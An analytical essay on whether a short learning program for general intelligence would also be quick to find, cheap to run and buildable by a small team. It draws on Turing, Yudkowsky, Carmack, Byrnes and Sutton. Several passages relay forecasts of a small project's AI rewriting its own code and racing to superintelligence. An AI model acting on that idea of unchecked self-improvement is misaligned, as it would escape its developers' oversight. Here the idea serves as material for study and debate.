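# Whether a short program for general intelligence would also be easy to find, cheap to run and within reach of a small team

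## Four different claims about a program for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a computer system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Many writers have argued that such a system would rest on a short learning program that has little knowledge built in and picks up the rest from data. Many of them also argue that if the program is short, someone will soon find it and be able to run it on a computer in a basement.

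Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a current version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which today's large language models lack, and that people will probably find it within 5 to 25 years. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to run the resulting system at human level, and even to train it from scratch. He expects that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would make it better than people in essentially every field. The hardware guess comes from his views about what the brain computes, but he expects so little further work mainly because he thinks the core is simple, and that inference needs a separate argument.

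The inference runs together four claims, which have different units.

The length claim is that a programmer could write the learning program behind general intelligence in few bits or few lines of code. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) quotes an interview with John Carmack, the video-game programmer who founded the AGI start-up Keen Technologies. Carmack expected the program to take tens of thousands of lines, which one person could conceivably write. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is roughly 3 to 30 million bits.

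The discovery claim is that people can find the program quickly, with few insights and few experiments. Carmack thought in 2023 that AGI was half a dozen insights away and gave his effort a 60% chance of initial success by 2030, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*. Insights are harder to count than years, because what one person counts as a single insight another may count as a chain of ten.

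The claim that the program is cheap to run means that training it to a human level, and then using it, takes little computation. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For comparison, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

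The team claim is that a small group could take the program from idea to working system. The effort is measured in people and money. When Dallas Innovates profiled Carmack's start-up, it had raised $20 million and its staff were Carmack, one engineer and his brother, with one or two more hires likely that year. The team claim depends on the other three, since a small group has to find the program, write it and pay for the computers. It could still be false if the other three are true, for example if a small group could not get the data.

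### Measuring the length of a program

The length claim has an exact mathematical measure. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which has a small description length because a one-line loop prints it. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print any number of them. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

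The number depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and not on x. The proof uses a compiler, a program that translates one language into another. Suppose someone has the shortest Java program for x and wants one in LISP. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, itself written in LISP, in front of the Java program gives a LISP program for x, and the only extra length is that of the compiler. The same trick works in the other direction.

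The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may matter a great deal for a program that people expect to be short, since the compiler can be longer than the program. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b does not mean much. A claim that the program for general intelligence takes 10,000 bits is therefore incomplete until its author names the language.

Description length is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary object x and return its description length, K(x). Writing a program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most the length of that program, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. So working code can support the length claim, but failing to find short code does little to refute it.

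A variant of the measure, the conditional description length K(x|y), is closer to how programmers talk. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, where y doesn't count toward the length. In everyday software, y is enormous. A programmer who imports a neural network library may need to write only a page of code, but that page leaves out the library, the language interpreter and the operating system. Two people can disagree about whether a program is short simply because one counts this existing software and the other doesn't. For the discovery claim, the conditional measure is usually more relevant, with y standing for everything researchers already know, because they only have to find the rest.

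### Neural networks, training and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. With random weights, the output is noise. Training adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful.

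In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy explains step by step a 200-line teaching program he wrote that carries out the whole procedure in miniature. The program trains a network on about 32,000 first names to predict the next letter of a name from the letters before it. It turns each of the 26 letters into a number, called a token, and uses a 27th token to mark where a name begins and ends. At each position the network outputs 27 probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

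The program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the network gave that token a probability of 1, and ln 27, or about 3.3, if it gave all 27 possible tokens equal probability. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. An optimiser moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with another name. After 1,000 cycles, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen from about 3.3 to about 2.37, and the network generates invented names such as "karai" and "vialan".

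Karpathy's network is a transformer, the 2017 neural network design on which today's large language models are based. Its distinctive step, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get a score for each, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. In the name "emma", for example, a prediction made at the second "m" can draw on the "e" two places back. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Large models repeat these two steps a hundred times or more.

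Using the trained network, which engineers call inference, is simpler. The weights stay fixed, and the program picks a token according to the network's output probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

### Program, data and trained model

Discussions of AGI often blur the learning program, the data and the trained model. In Karpathy's example, the learning program is the 200 lines of code, the data are the list of names, and the trained model is the set of weights that training produces, which is 4,192 numbers. Karpathy puts current models at hundreds of billions of weights, trained on trillions of tokens. The length claim concerns only the learning program, so the size of a trained model doesn't count against it. Nor can we infer from a program's shortness how much data or arithmetic the model will need.

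A short program can produce a large model. The AlphaZero system, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, with no data from human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, while the resulting models are large and play better than any person. Measured by description length, such a model contains almost no new information, because anyone with the program and its random starting numbers could regenerate every weight. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect in the measure, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose another that counts only the structure an observer with limited computing power can extract. Their objection also bears on the claim about how much computation the program would need, because K measures a program's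 length but not its running time. A program that finishes in a second can have the same description length as one that runs for billions of years.

Short programs are also limited in what they can learn. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg 2006), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, studies programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence. It counts a sequence as learned if the errors eventually stop. A very simple predictor can learn some sequences of any complexity. For example, one that always answers 0 will learn every sequence that ends in unbroken zeros, however complex its beginning. But the paper shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n must itself have a description length of about n. How much this constrains the length claim depends on the range of patterns general intelligence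 has to cover, and people certainly do not learn all patterns.

### Training, use and experiments

Computation also divides into three parts. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final model. Running the model then takes more compute for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two and notes that developers have recently gained a lot by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Experimental compute goes into trials, including failed ones, before and alongside the final run.

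Experiments can use far more computation than the final training run they prepare for. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, found that development work took 68.5% of the computation in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and more than 91% in every later stage. It also cites an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10–23% of what three major AI companies spend on computation for research and development. For Moshi, a speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) put the final run's share at 0.9% to 15.5%, depending on the component and the stage of training.

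Much of that spending went on choosing data and settings for designs whose outline was already known, so it does not measure the cost of discovering a new kind of learning program. It does show that a model's training compute can be a small part of what its developers paid for. The running-cost claim covers training and use, while experiments fall under the discovery claim. A team has to pay for all three.

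### Perfect chess: a short program that nobody can run

Chess is a simple case in which some of these claims hold and others do not. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described a method that would play perfectly. It would consider every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards. The process must eventually stop because the rules do not allow endless games.

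As a program, this is a single function that calls itself. Let V(P) be the value of position P for the player whose turn it is: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give V(P) directly. Otherwise

V(P) = the largest value of −V(P′), over all positions P′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The function takes about ten lines. Most of the remaining code defines how the pieces move, and the whole program fits into a few dozen compact lines. The idea is also easy to think of, and Shannon explained it in a few sentences.

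Running it would take far too much computation. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of university course slides, estimates that modern hardware is about 10^8 times faster, which would still leave about 10^98 years. Even if each variation took a single operation, the search would need as much computation as 10^94 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

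More efficient versions of the search are still impractical. Skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result reduces the count to about 10^60 at best. Storing each result, so that no position is evaluated twice, leaves roughly 10^43 positions by Shannon's estimate, which is more than any memory could hold. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search is therefore short and was easy to think of, but running it would take more computation than a team of any size could manage.

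Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position. Using it would take only one lookup per move, but writing it out would take about 10^43 entries. Its description length is still tiny, because the exhaustive search could print the entire dictionary, given enough time.

Exhaustive search would also solve Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A program can instead write the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Both programs are short and play perfectly, but the second runs almost instantly however large the piles are. Somebody had to discover the rule about columns, and a short program of that kind may be hard to find.

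The chess example does not show how much computation general intelligence would need. People do not play perfect chess, and Shannon went on to design a program that looks only a few moves ahead and roughly evaluates the resulting positions. The example shows only that a program can be short and easy to find yet still need a lot of computation to run, so each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

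| Claim | Unit | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Bits or lines of code, in a named language and with named libraries | A complete program that works, and the size of everything it takes for granted |
| Discovery | Years, insights, experiments | How long people searched, and how many ideas and failed trials came before success; theory about the cost of searching for programs |
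| Running cost | FLOP | The computation that systems need for training and use at a given level of ability, and how far better programs reduce it |
| Team | People and money | The size and budget of groups that went from idea to working system, including what they borrowed from others |

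## The view that the program is short, quick to find, cheap and within reach of a few people

The idea that a machine could start from a small program and learn the rest is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing set it out at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he also proposed the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing hoped that machines would play the game well by the end of the century, and he wanted to know how much work it would take to build such a machine.

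### Turing's child machine

Turing first estimated how much work it would take to write the whole mind by hand. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits of storage to play the imitation game well, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. That is 3,000 person-years, which would produce about 10^9 digits at some 330 working days a year. Turing remarked that a faster method seemed desirable.

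Turing's faster method was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that the programmer has to supply only the initial state. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that there was so little mechanism "that something like it can be easily programmed". In today's terms, the child machine is a learning program, its education is the data, and the adult mind is the trained model. The 3,000 person-years were his estimate for writing the trained model by hand.

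The word "easily" changes the hope from a claim about length to a claim about effort. But Turing warned almost at once that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with changes to the machine in place of mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can think of a change that is likely to cure it. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

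Turing treated the search as a separate problem and didn't estimate how many attempts it would need. He also didn't say how many people it would take to build the child machine, since his figure of sixty workers was for the method he wanted to avoid. He left room for disagreement about the program's length too. He wrote that one could make the child machine as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its storage.

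Turing did argue separately that the program would be cheap to run. Machines with 10^7 bits of storage were already practicable in 1950. He thought that computers probably did not need to get any faster, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This compares one part with one cell. A brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, all working at the same time, while the computers of 1950 carried out one operation after another. A part that is a thousand times faster than a nerve cell can do the work of only a thousand nerve cells by taking them in turn. Turing believed that only a very small fraction of the brain does the higher kinds of thinking, but that fraction would have to be about one part in 86 million for the thousandfold speed advantage to be enough.

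Educating the program would also take work, and he assumed it would take about as much as educating a human child. He told his readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

### Yudkowsky: insight in place of computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Turing's hope into a prediction about a small team. He argued that one project could build an AI that improved its own code and quickly pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that people share across a whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts on the question from late 2008 and the transcript of a live debate in 2011.

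Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, meaning the program's structure rather than the facts stored in it, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. His standard example was the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which lets a program reason about causes in any field. He published these statements in a list of his positions that explicitly left out the justifications.

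Elsewhere in the debate he argued by analogy with alchemy. Alchemists found their work hard because they didn't know any chemistry, and much of it became easy once scientists understood the subject. In the same way, decades of failure in AI may show only that researchers are confused about intelligence. The analogy is a fair reason to doubt that the answer must be enormously complicated, but not to expect it soon, since alchemists worked for many centuries before anyone had a science of chemistry.

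By December 2008, Yudkowsky had distinguished the claims about the program's length, its discovery and the size of the team. When Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur and how many of them AI would need, Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a very different question from whether people are likely to obtain them in a reasonable time, and how large a group would do so. He said the questions should be taken separately and in order.

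Yudkowsky also had his own reasons for thinking that the hardware would be cheap. That month he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. He thought that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly, and that slow neurons forced it to use wasteful methods. A neuron fires at most a hundred or so times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran two billion cycles. The brain must therefore do its real-time work in fewer than about a hundred successive steps, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. He suspected that most of this parallel work consists of looking up stored results, which a fast processor would not need to do. If he was right, the brain's total computation greatly overstates what a well-designed program would need.

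He described the desktop figure as "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". In another post that day he wrote of a midsize computer cluster that would think much faster than a person, and in 2011 he spoke of a large cluster that might produce knowledge a million times faster than people do. These guesses are about machines of different ability, so they don't contradict one another, but they leave it very uncertain how much hardware a human-level system would need.

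None of this depends on the program being short. Yudkowsky expected the program to need little computing power because he expected its designers to understand what they were building. He believed that people could replace insight with computation, but that a small gap in insight would take a great deal of computation to fill. Someone who understood nothing about intelligence could still produce it by simulating evolution, he wrote, though this might take a computer the size of the Moon. In 2011 he described natural selection as a single, simple algorithm that had needed billions of years to produce the human brain, so he knew that a simple procedure can take an enormous amount of computation to run.

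### The brain in a box in a basement

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky summed up his view with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a team much like the hopeful AI projects of the time gains some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and after working in its basement for a while creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

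An audience member asked whether government secrecy might concentrate the technology, and Yudkowsky's answer contains his best argument for a small team. People know in principle how to build a star, he said, so they know it is difficult, because it would take gathering a vast amount of hydrogen in one place. Nobody knows how to build a mind, so that feels difficult too, but the feeling may come only from confusion. If confusion is the obstacle, adding staff or computers won't remove it. Progress requires finding researchers who are bright enough and letting them work on the problem itself, without asking for results within two years to justify the grant.

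This is a reasonable case for using small groups to find the idea, but it does not cover the later engineering, which may need a large staff. Yudkowsky expected the AI to take over that work by improving itself. His claim that a small team would be enough therefore depends on a further prediction that the first working version would already program well enough to replace the missing engineers.

In the same debate he argued from the genome that the brain's design is fairly simple. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of it to be junk. On his figures, at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, is useful. The roughly thirty thousand genes also have to specify the whole body, not just the brain. He concluded that the brain is simpler than Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity much more effectively.

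Yudkowsky also said that the brain probably doesn't embody a thousand deep mathematical insights into intelligence, and he thought researchers needed about ten more. To get this number, he counted a book by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, as one insight, then looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asked how many more of that size the field seemed to lack. He acknowledged that this was one of his more intuitive judgements. The genome's size gives the estimate little support, because 600 million bits could hold ten insights or ten thousand.

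Later that evening, Hanson objected that a box in a basement would need a great many architectural advances to outcompete the world. Yudkowsky answered that it might need only one or two, fewer than he had said earlier. He had in mind something like the change that separated people from chimpanzees. The two lineages split about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much new machinery, yet the two species differ immensely in what they can do.

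In terms of conditional description length, this means that the human brain has a short description for someone who already has the chimpanzee brain. Engineers don't have a chimpanzee brain to start from. The comparison suggests that a team that had already built something close to general intelligence might find the last step small, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the AI of 2011 was from general intelligence.

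In 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier during the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. In 2008 he had said emphatically that he was not using neural networks. He had also listed five schemes by which people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence, including buying a supercomputer as fast as the brain and running the most advanced neural network on it. He granted that copying the brain part by part and re-running evolution, two of the five schemes, would eventually work, but he did not say so of the neural network.

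Yudkowsky took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions, and he still expected a sufficiently capable AI to improve itself explosively. The concession mildly supports the claim that the program would be easy to find, since researchers obtained quite general abilities with fewer deep insights than he had thought necessary. It counts against the claim that the program would be cheap to run, because deep learning advanced largely by using more computation, which he had expected insight to replace.

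### Carmack: a program that one person could write

John Carmack was confident that one person could write the code for AGI, which he estimated at a few tens of thousands of lines. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, a 2023 interview, he contrasted that with the 20 to 30 million lines of the Chrome browser and the roughly 20 million that run Twitter. Programs of that size are too long for one person to type in a lifetime.

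His main reason was again the genome. He said that all of a person's DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and that the part that specifies the brain is perhaps 40 megabytes (320 million bits), "and it's not tightly coded". His tens of thousands of lines of code, at 3 to 30 million bits, would be ten to a hundred times shorter than that. His argument relies on loose coding to explain the gap, but he didn't estimate how loose the coding is. Computers also read code rather than DNA, and a translator from one to the other might itself be long.

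The size of the genome is a good argument that the program is short, because the brain is the only proven example of general intelligence and its inherited instructions are finite and fairly small. But it doesn't limit how long people will search for the program, how much computation the program will need or how many people will have to work on it.

Carmack also argued for a short program by pointing to existing AI systems. The language model GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each had only thousands of lines of source code, he said, on top of a large framework that other people had written. Working software is stronger evidence than an analogy with cells. But none of the three was an AGI, so although they show that impressive systems can have short programs, the remaining abilities may need longer ones.

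He based his estimate of half a dozen missing insights on recent history. The advances of the previous decade had come from a handful of relatively simple ideas, which made perfect sense to him once he had learned them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, had given him a list of about 40 papers and told him they contained 90% of what mattered.

A reading list of this kind is a poor guide to how hard its ideas were to find. It leaves out the ideas people tried and abandoned, and an idea that is easy to understand may have taken years to work out. Carmack's estimate may be right, but he based it on how simple the successful ideas look now.

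He compared hardware by number of connections, putting the brain at up to 100 trillion and GPT-3 at about 160 billion, which left computers short by a factor of 500 or so. He thought this comparison was far too pessimistic, because brains are slow and sloppy and spend effort on things that don't matter much. He expected sufficient hardware to be reasonably common within a decade. Like Yudkowsky's desktop argument, this one rests on the inefficiency of brains, not on how short the program is.

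Carmack did not think a short program would do much on a small machine. He described both the brain and the AI of his day as "a simple program exploited at massive scale". He also said in Dallas Innovates that he was going back to papers from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, since some of their ideas may have failed only because their authors had one-megahertz computers. If he is right about those papers, computing power affects how easy the program is to find as well as how much it costs to run. A researcher could write the correct program, test it on hardware that is too weak and conclude that it doesn't work.

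He gave a 60% chance that somebody would show clear signs of life in AGI by 2030, but he put his own chances at a couple of percent. He said that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of getting there before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories, and he admitted that a team of researchers was more likely to succeed.

Carmack worked apart from the big laboratories to add variety to the search. They hire from the same pool of academics and can reproduce one another's results within a couple of months, so he thought an outsider who searched elsewhere would add more than another researcher among them. He compared himself to one of the random starting points that engineers use when they train a model several times. He claimed that one person could write the program, but not that one person, or his own small company, would probably be the one to find it.

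### Byrnes: a simple core that may be hard to find

*Foom & Doom 1*, by Steven Byrnes, is the fullest defence of the whole view today, and it gives a figure for nearly every stage. Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has something like 100 million repeating units of about six layers each. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. The same tissue learns to see, speak, move and reason. People with this one brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

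This adds to the argument from the genome, which limits only the total number of bits. If Byrnes is right, those bits describe one general method, and an AI built on it could take up industrial design or learn to control an unfamiliar robot as a person does, without an engineer adapting it to each new job. He knows that people dispute the uniformity of the cortex, and says that those who do can consider the whole brain instead, whose design still has to fit in the genome. That supports a weaker conclusion, because a design small enough for the genome can still be a collection of many specialised parts, which engineers might have to work out one by one.

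Byrnes addresses the objection that someone would already have found a much more powerful kind of AI if one were possible. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise very large profits, but names a few things that arguably could have come many years earlier, among them wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He does not argue that the core must be easy to find because it is simple.

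He then notes that in mathematics, a proof can look elegant in hindsight and still take enormous work to discover. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused people for decades before Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. Byrnes uses Pearl's work, which Yudkowsky had used as a unit for counting how many insights were missing, to show how long a single insight can take.

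These examples answer the objection by showing that something simple and valuable can remain undiscovered. They also mean that simplicity is no reason to expect a quick search. Byrnes himself reports that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex, and that dozens of theories about its layers all conflict.

His estimate of 5 to 25 years therefore rests on other evidence. For the short end, he points out that large language models didn't exist in 2018 and GPT-4 arrived in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts in between. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. For the long end, he doesn't think anyone can confidently rule out the search lasting until 2050. He doubts that people will succeed in under five years, based on his own impression of where the research stands, and he allows that it might take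 more than 25. The range is a judgement about how fast research fields move, and he says that nobody knows how long the search will take.

Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new kind of AI only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. If they turn out to be better at research than that, the search could be shorter than he thinks.

### The case for one graphics card

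Byrnes offers little argument in this essay for his guess that a single gaming graphics card would be enough. The guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

He does argue that the cost of today's models is a poor guide, because different learning algorithms get different performance from the same amount of computation. When researchers plotted performance against computation for transformers and for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another, the curves differed. A very different algorithm could have a very different curve, but that curve could be worse as well as better, so the comparison removes an objection to his guess without making the guess more likely. His case depends mainly on his interpretation of the brain.

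*Foom & Doom 1* also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. Byrnes uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre chips and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that engineers usually use for training, so ten running at that rate would need a little over three weeks, which roughly agrees with his figure.

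A single gaming card is several times slower than an H100 and would need years for the same amount of computation, where Byrnes suggests many months. To finish in that time, training would have to take well under a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. The difference matters little for the main point, because a small company or a university department could also afford ten H100s. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, which is one reason he is pessimistic about regulation.

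### The last 30 person-years

Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the final stretch of the work. That stretch begins when the new kind of AI first does something that people find impressive and relevant to AGI, such as helping with AI research. It ends with superintelligence, meaning a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes says that reaching the start of this stretch will take a lot of work, which the figure excludes. By his account, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models improve until they automate AI research.

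Byrnes's main reason for such a low number is that the core is simple. The most interesting of his several other reasons concerns imitation. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also ties them to existing human knowledge. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to build its understanding from nothing. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes says a language model trained without any grammatical text would never do this.

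He therefore thinks the new AI would look useless for most of its development, because any obstacle to superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. By the time it could do those things, its developers would already have overcome the obstacles. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human player and very little more to take far beyond it.

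The comparison supports him on programming effort more than on computation. A commenter on the essay used the training record of DeepMind's Go programs to estimate that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. The commenter also noted that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. If general intelligence needs 300 times as much computation for the same step, a project that began on one graphics card would end on several hundred, which is modest for a large AI company but too many for a basement project.

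Byrnes also argues that AI could go well beyond the human level. Developers could give a brain-like AI more neurons, speed and curiosity, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. He anticipates the objection that developers would use these advantages early to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so progress through the human range would be gradual. He answers that gradual progress would require some missing ingredient that is slow to supply. Without it, the AI would have to be able to do impressive things but remain below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of an ingredient that fits this description.

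In a note, Byrnes mentions that there might be ten thousand small obstacles instead of a single large one. He responds mainly by referring back to the program's simple core. This is the only place where he uses shortness to settle a question about effort, and he has independent reasons for his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Elsewhere he keeps the claims separate. He bases his argument about the program's length on the brain, treats the time of discovery as very uncertain, and takes the running cost from a separate estimate.

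The fact that a program is short is only weak evidence that it can be found with few experiments. Engineers often improve a learning program without making it longer, by changing a constant, swapping one operation for another of the same size or reordering two steps, and it can take many experiments to find out which changes help. Byrnes has a partial reply. He expects that once researchers understand the brain in broad outline, those who get stuck will take such details from the 100,000 or so existing papers on how it works. That would shorten the work if the papers contain the right details in a usable form, but neuroscientists who have the same papers still don't agree on what the layers of the cortex do.

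## The views that separate the claims or deny that the program is short

Some researchers agree that the learning program is simple but think it works only because it can use an enormous amount of computation. Others doubt that a short program exists, because they see intelligence as a large stock of tools and knowledge. Either view makes it less likely that a small team could build general intelligence on modest hardware.

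### Sutton: simple methods win by using more computation

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation end up far ahead of methods with human knowledge built in.

He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Computers stay about equally fast during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and a method that can use it overtakes the others. By then the built-in knowledge is often a hindrance because it has complicated the program.

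Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

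Sutton chose these cases himself, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. He also grants that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. His examples are good evidence that successful programs contain little human knowledge, but they don't show that these programs contain none.

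In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton gives no figure for the program's length, but he separates the contents of a mind, which he calls "irredeemably complex", from the methods that find those contents. He wants researchers to build only the methods. The contents correspond to a trained model and the methods to a learning program. Taking knowledge out of a program usually makes it shorter, so the essay gives some support to the claim that the program is short.

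Sutton's account does not support the idea that the program would be cheap to run, since it holds that simple methods win by using more computation than their rivals. It also suggests that people can have the right idea long before they can use it. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that the Go program AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon with an innovation in how it searched. TD-Gammon was a backgammon program from the early 1990s, more than twenty years before AlphaGo.

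### What Sutton has said since

Sutton doesn't fully agree with the many AI developers who cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called these models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They can use huge amounts of computation, but they get their knowledge from text that people wrote, and the supply of text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

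Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. He was generalising from history, and he told Patel in the same conversation that the bitter lesson describes one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

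He has also clarified that algorithms matter, and that he wants "fancy algorithms" provided they improve with more computation. His proposed design, OaK, can be outlined briefly. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises it in three features: every part keeps learning, each weight has its own learned rate of change, and the system keeps creating new abstractions.

Having a short outline has not made the search quick. In 2022 Sutton set out a twelve-step research plan. The second step is continual deep learning, which means updating a neural network from a stream of new experience without destroying what it already knows. In 2026 he had not yet achieved this step, and said he hoped to in the next couple of years.

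Sutton's career also shows how much the camps overlap. In 2023 he joined Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, and said the two had "a common view of what is needed", according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). He left in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) quotes him as saying they wanted to follow "a slightly different path". Javed told Sequoia Capital that the lab would deliberately stay small at first because few people share its approach.

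Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed said that this is impossible with current technology because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton replied that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so the goal is plausible if the same agent could run on 2,000 watts today.

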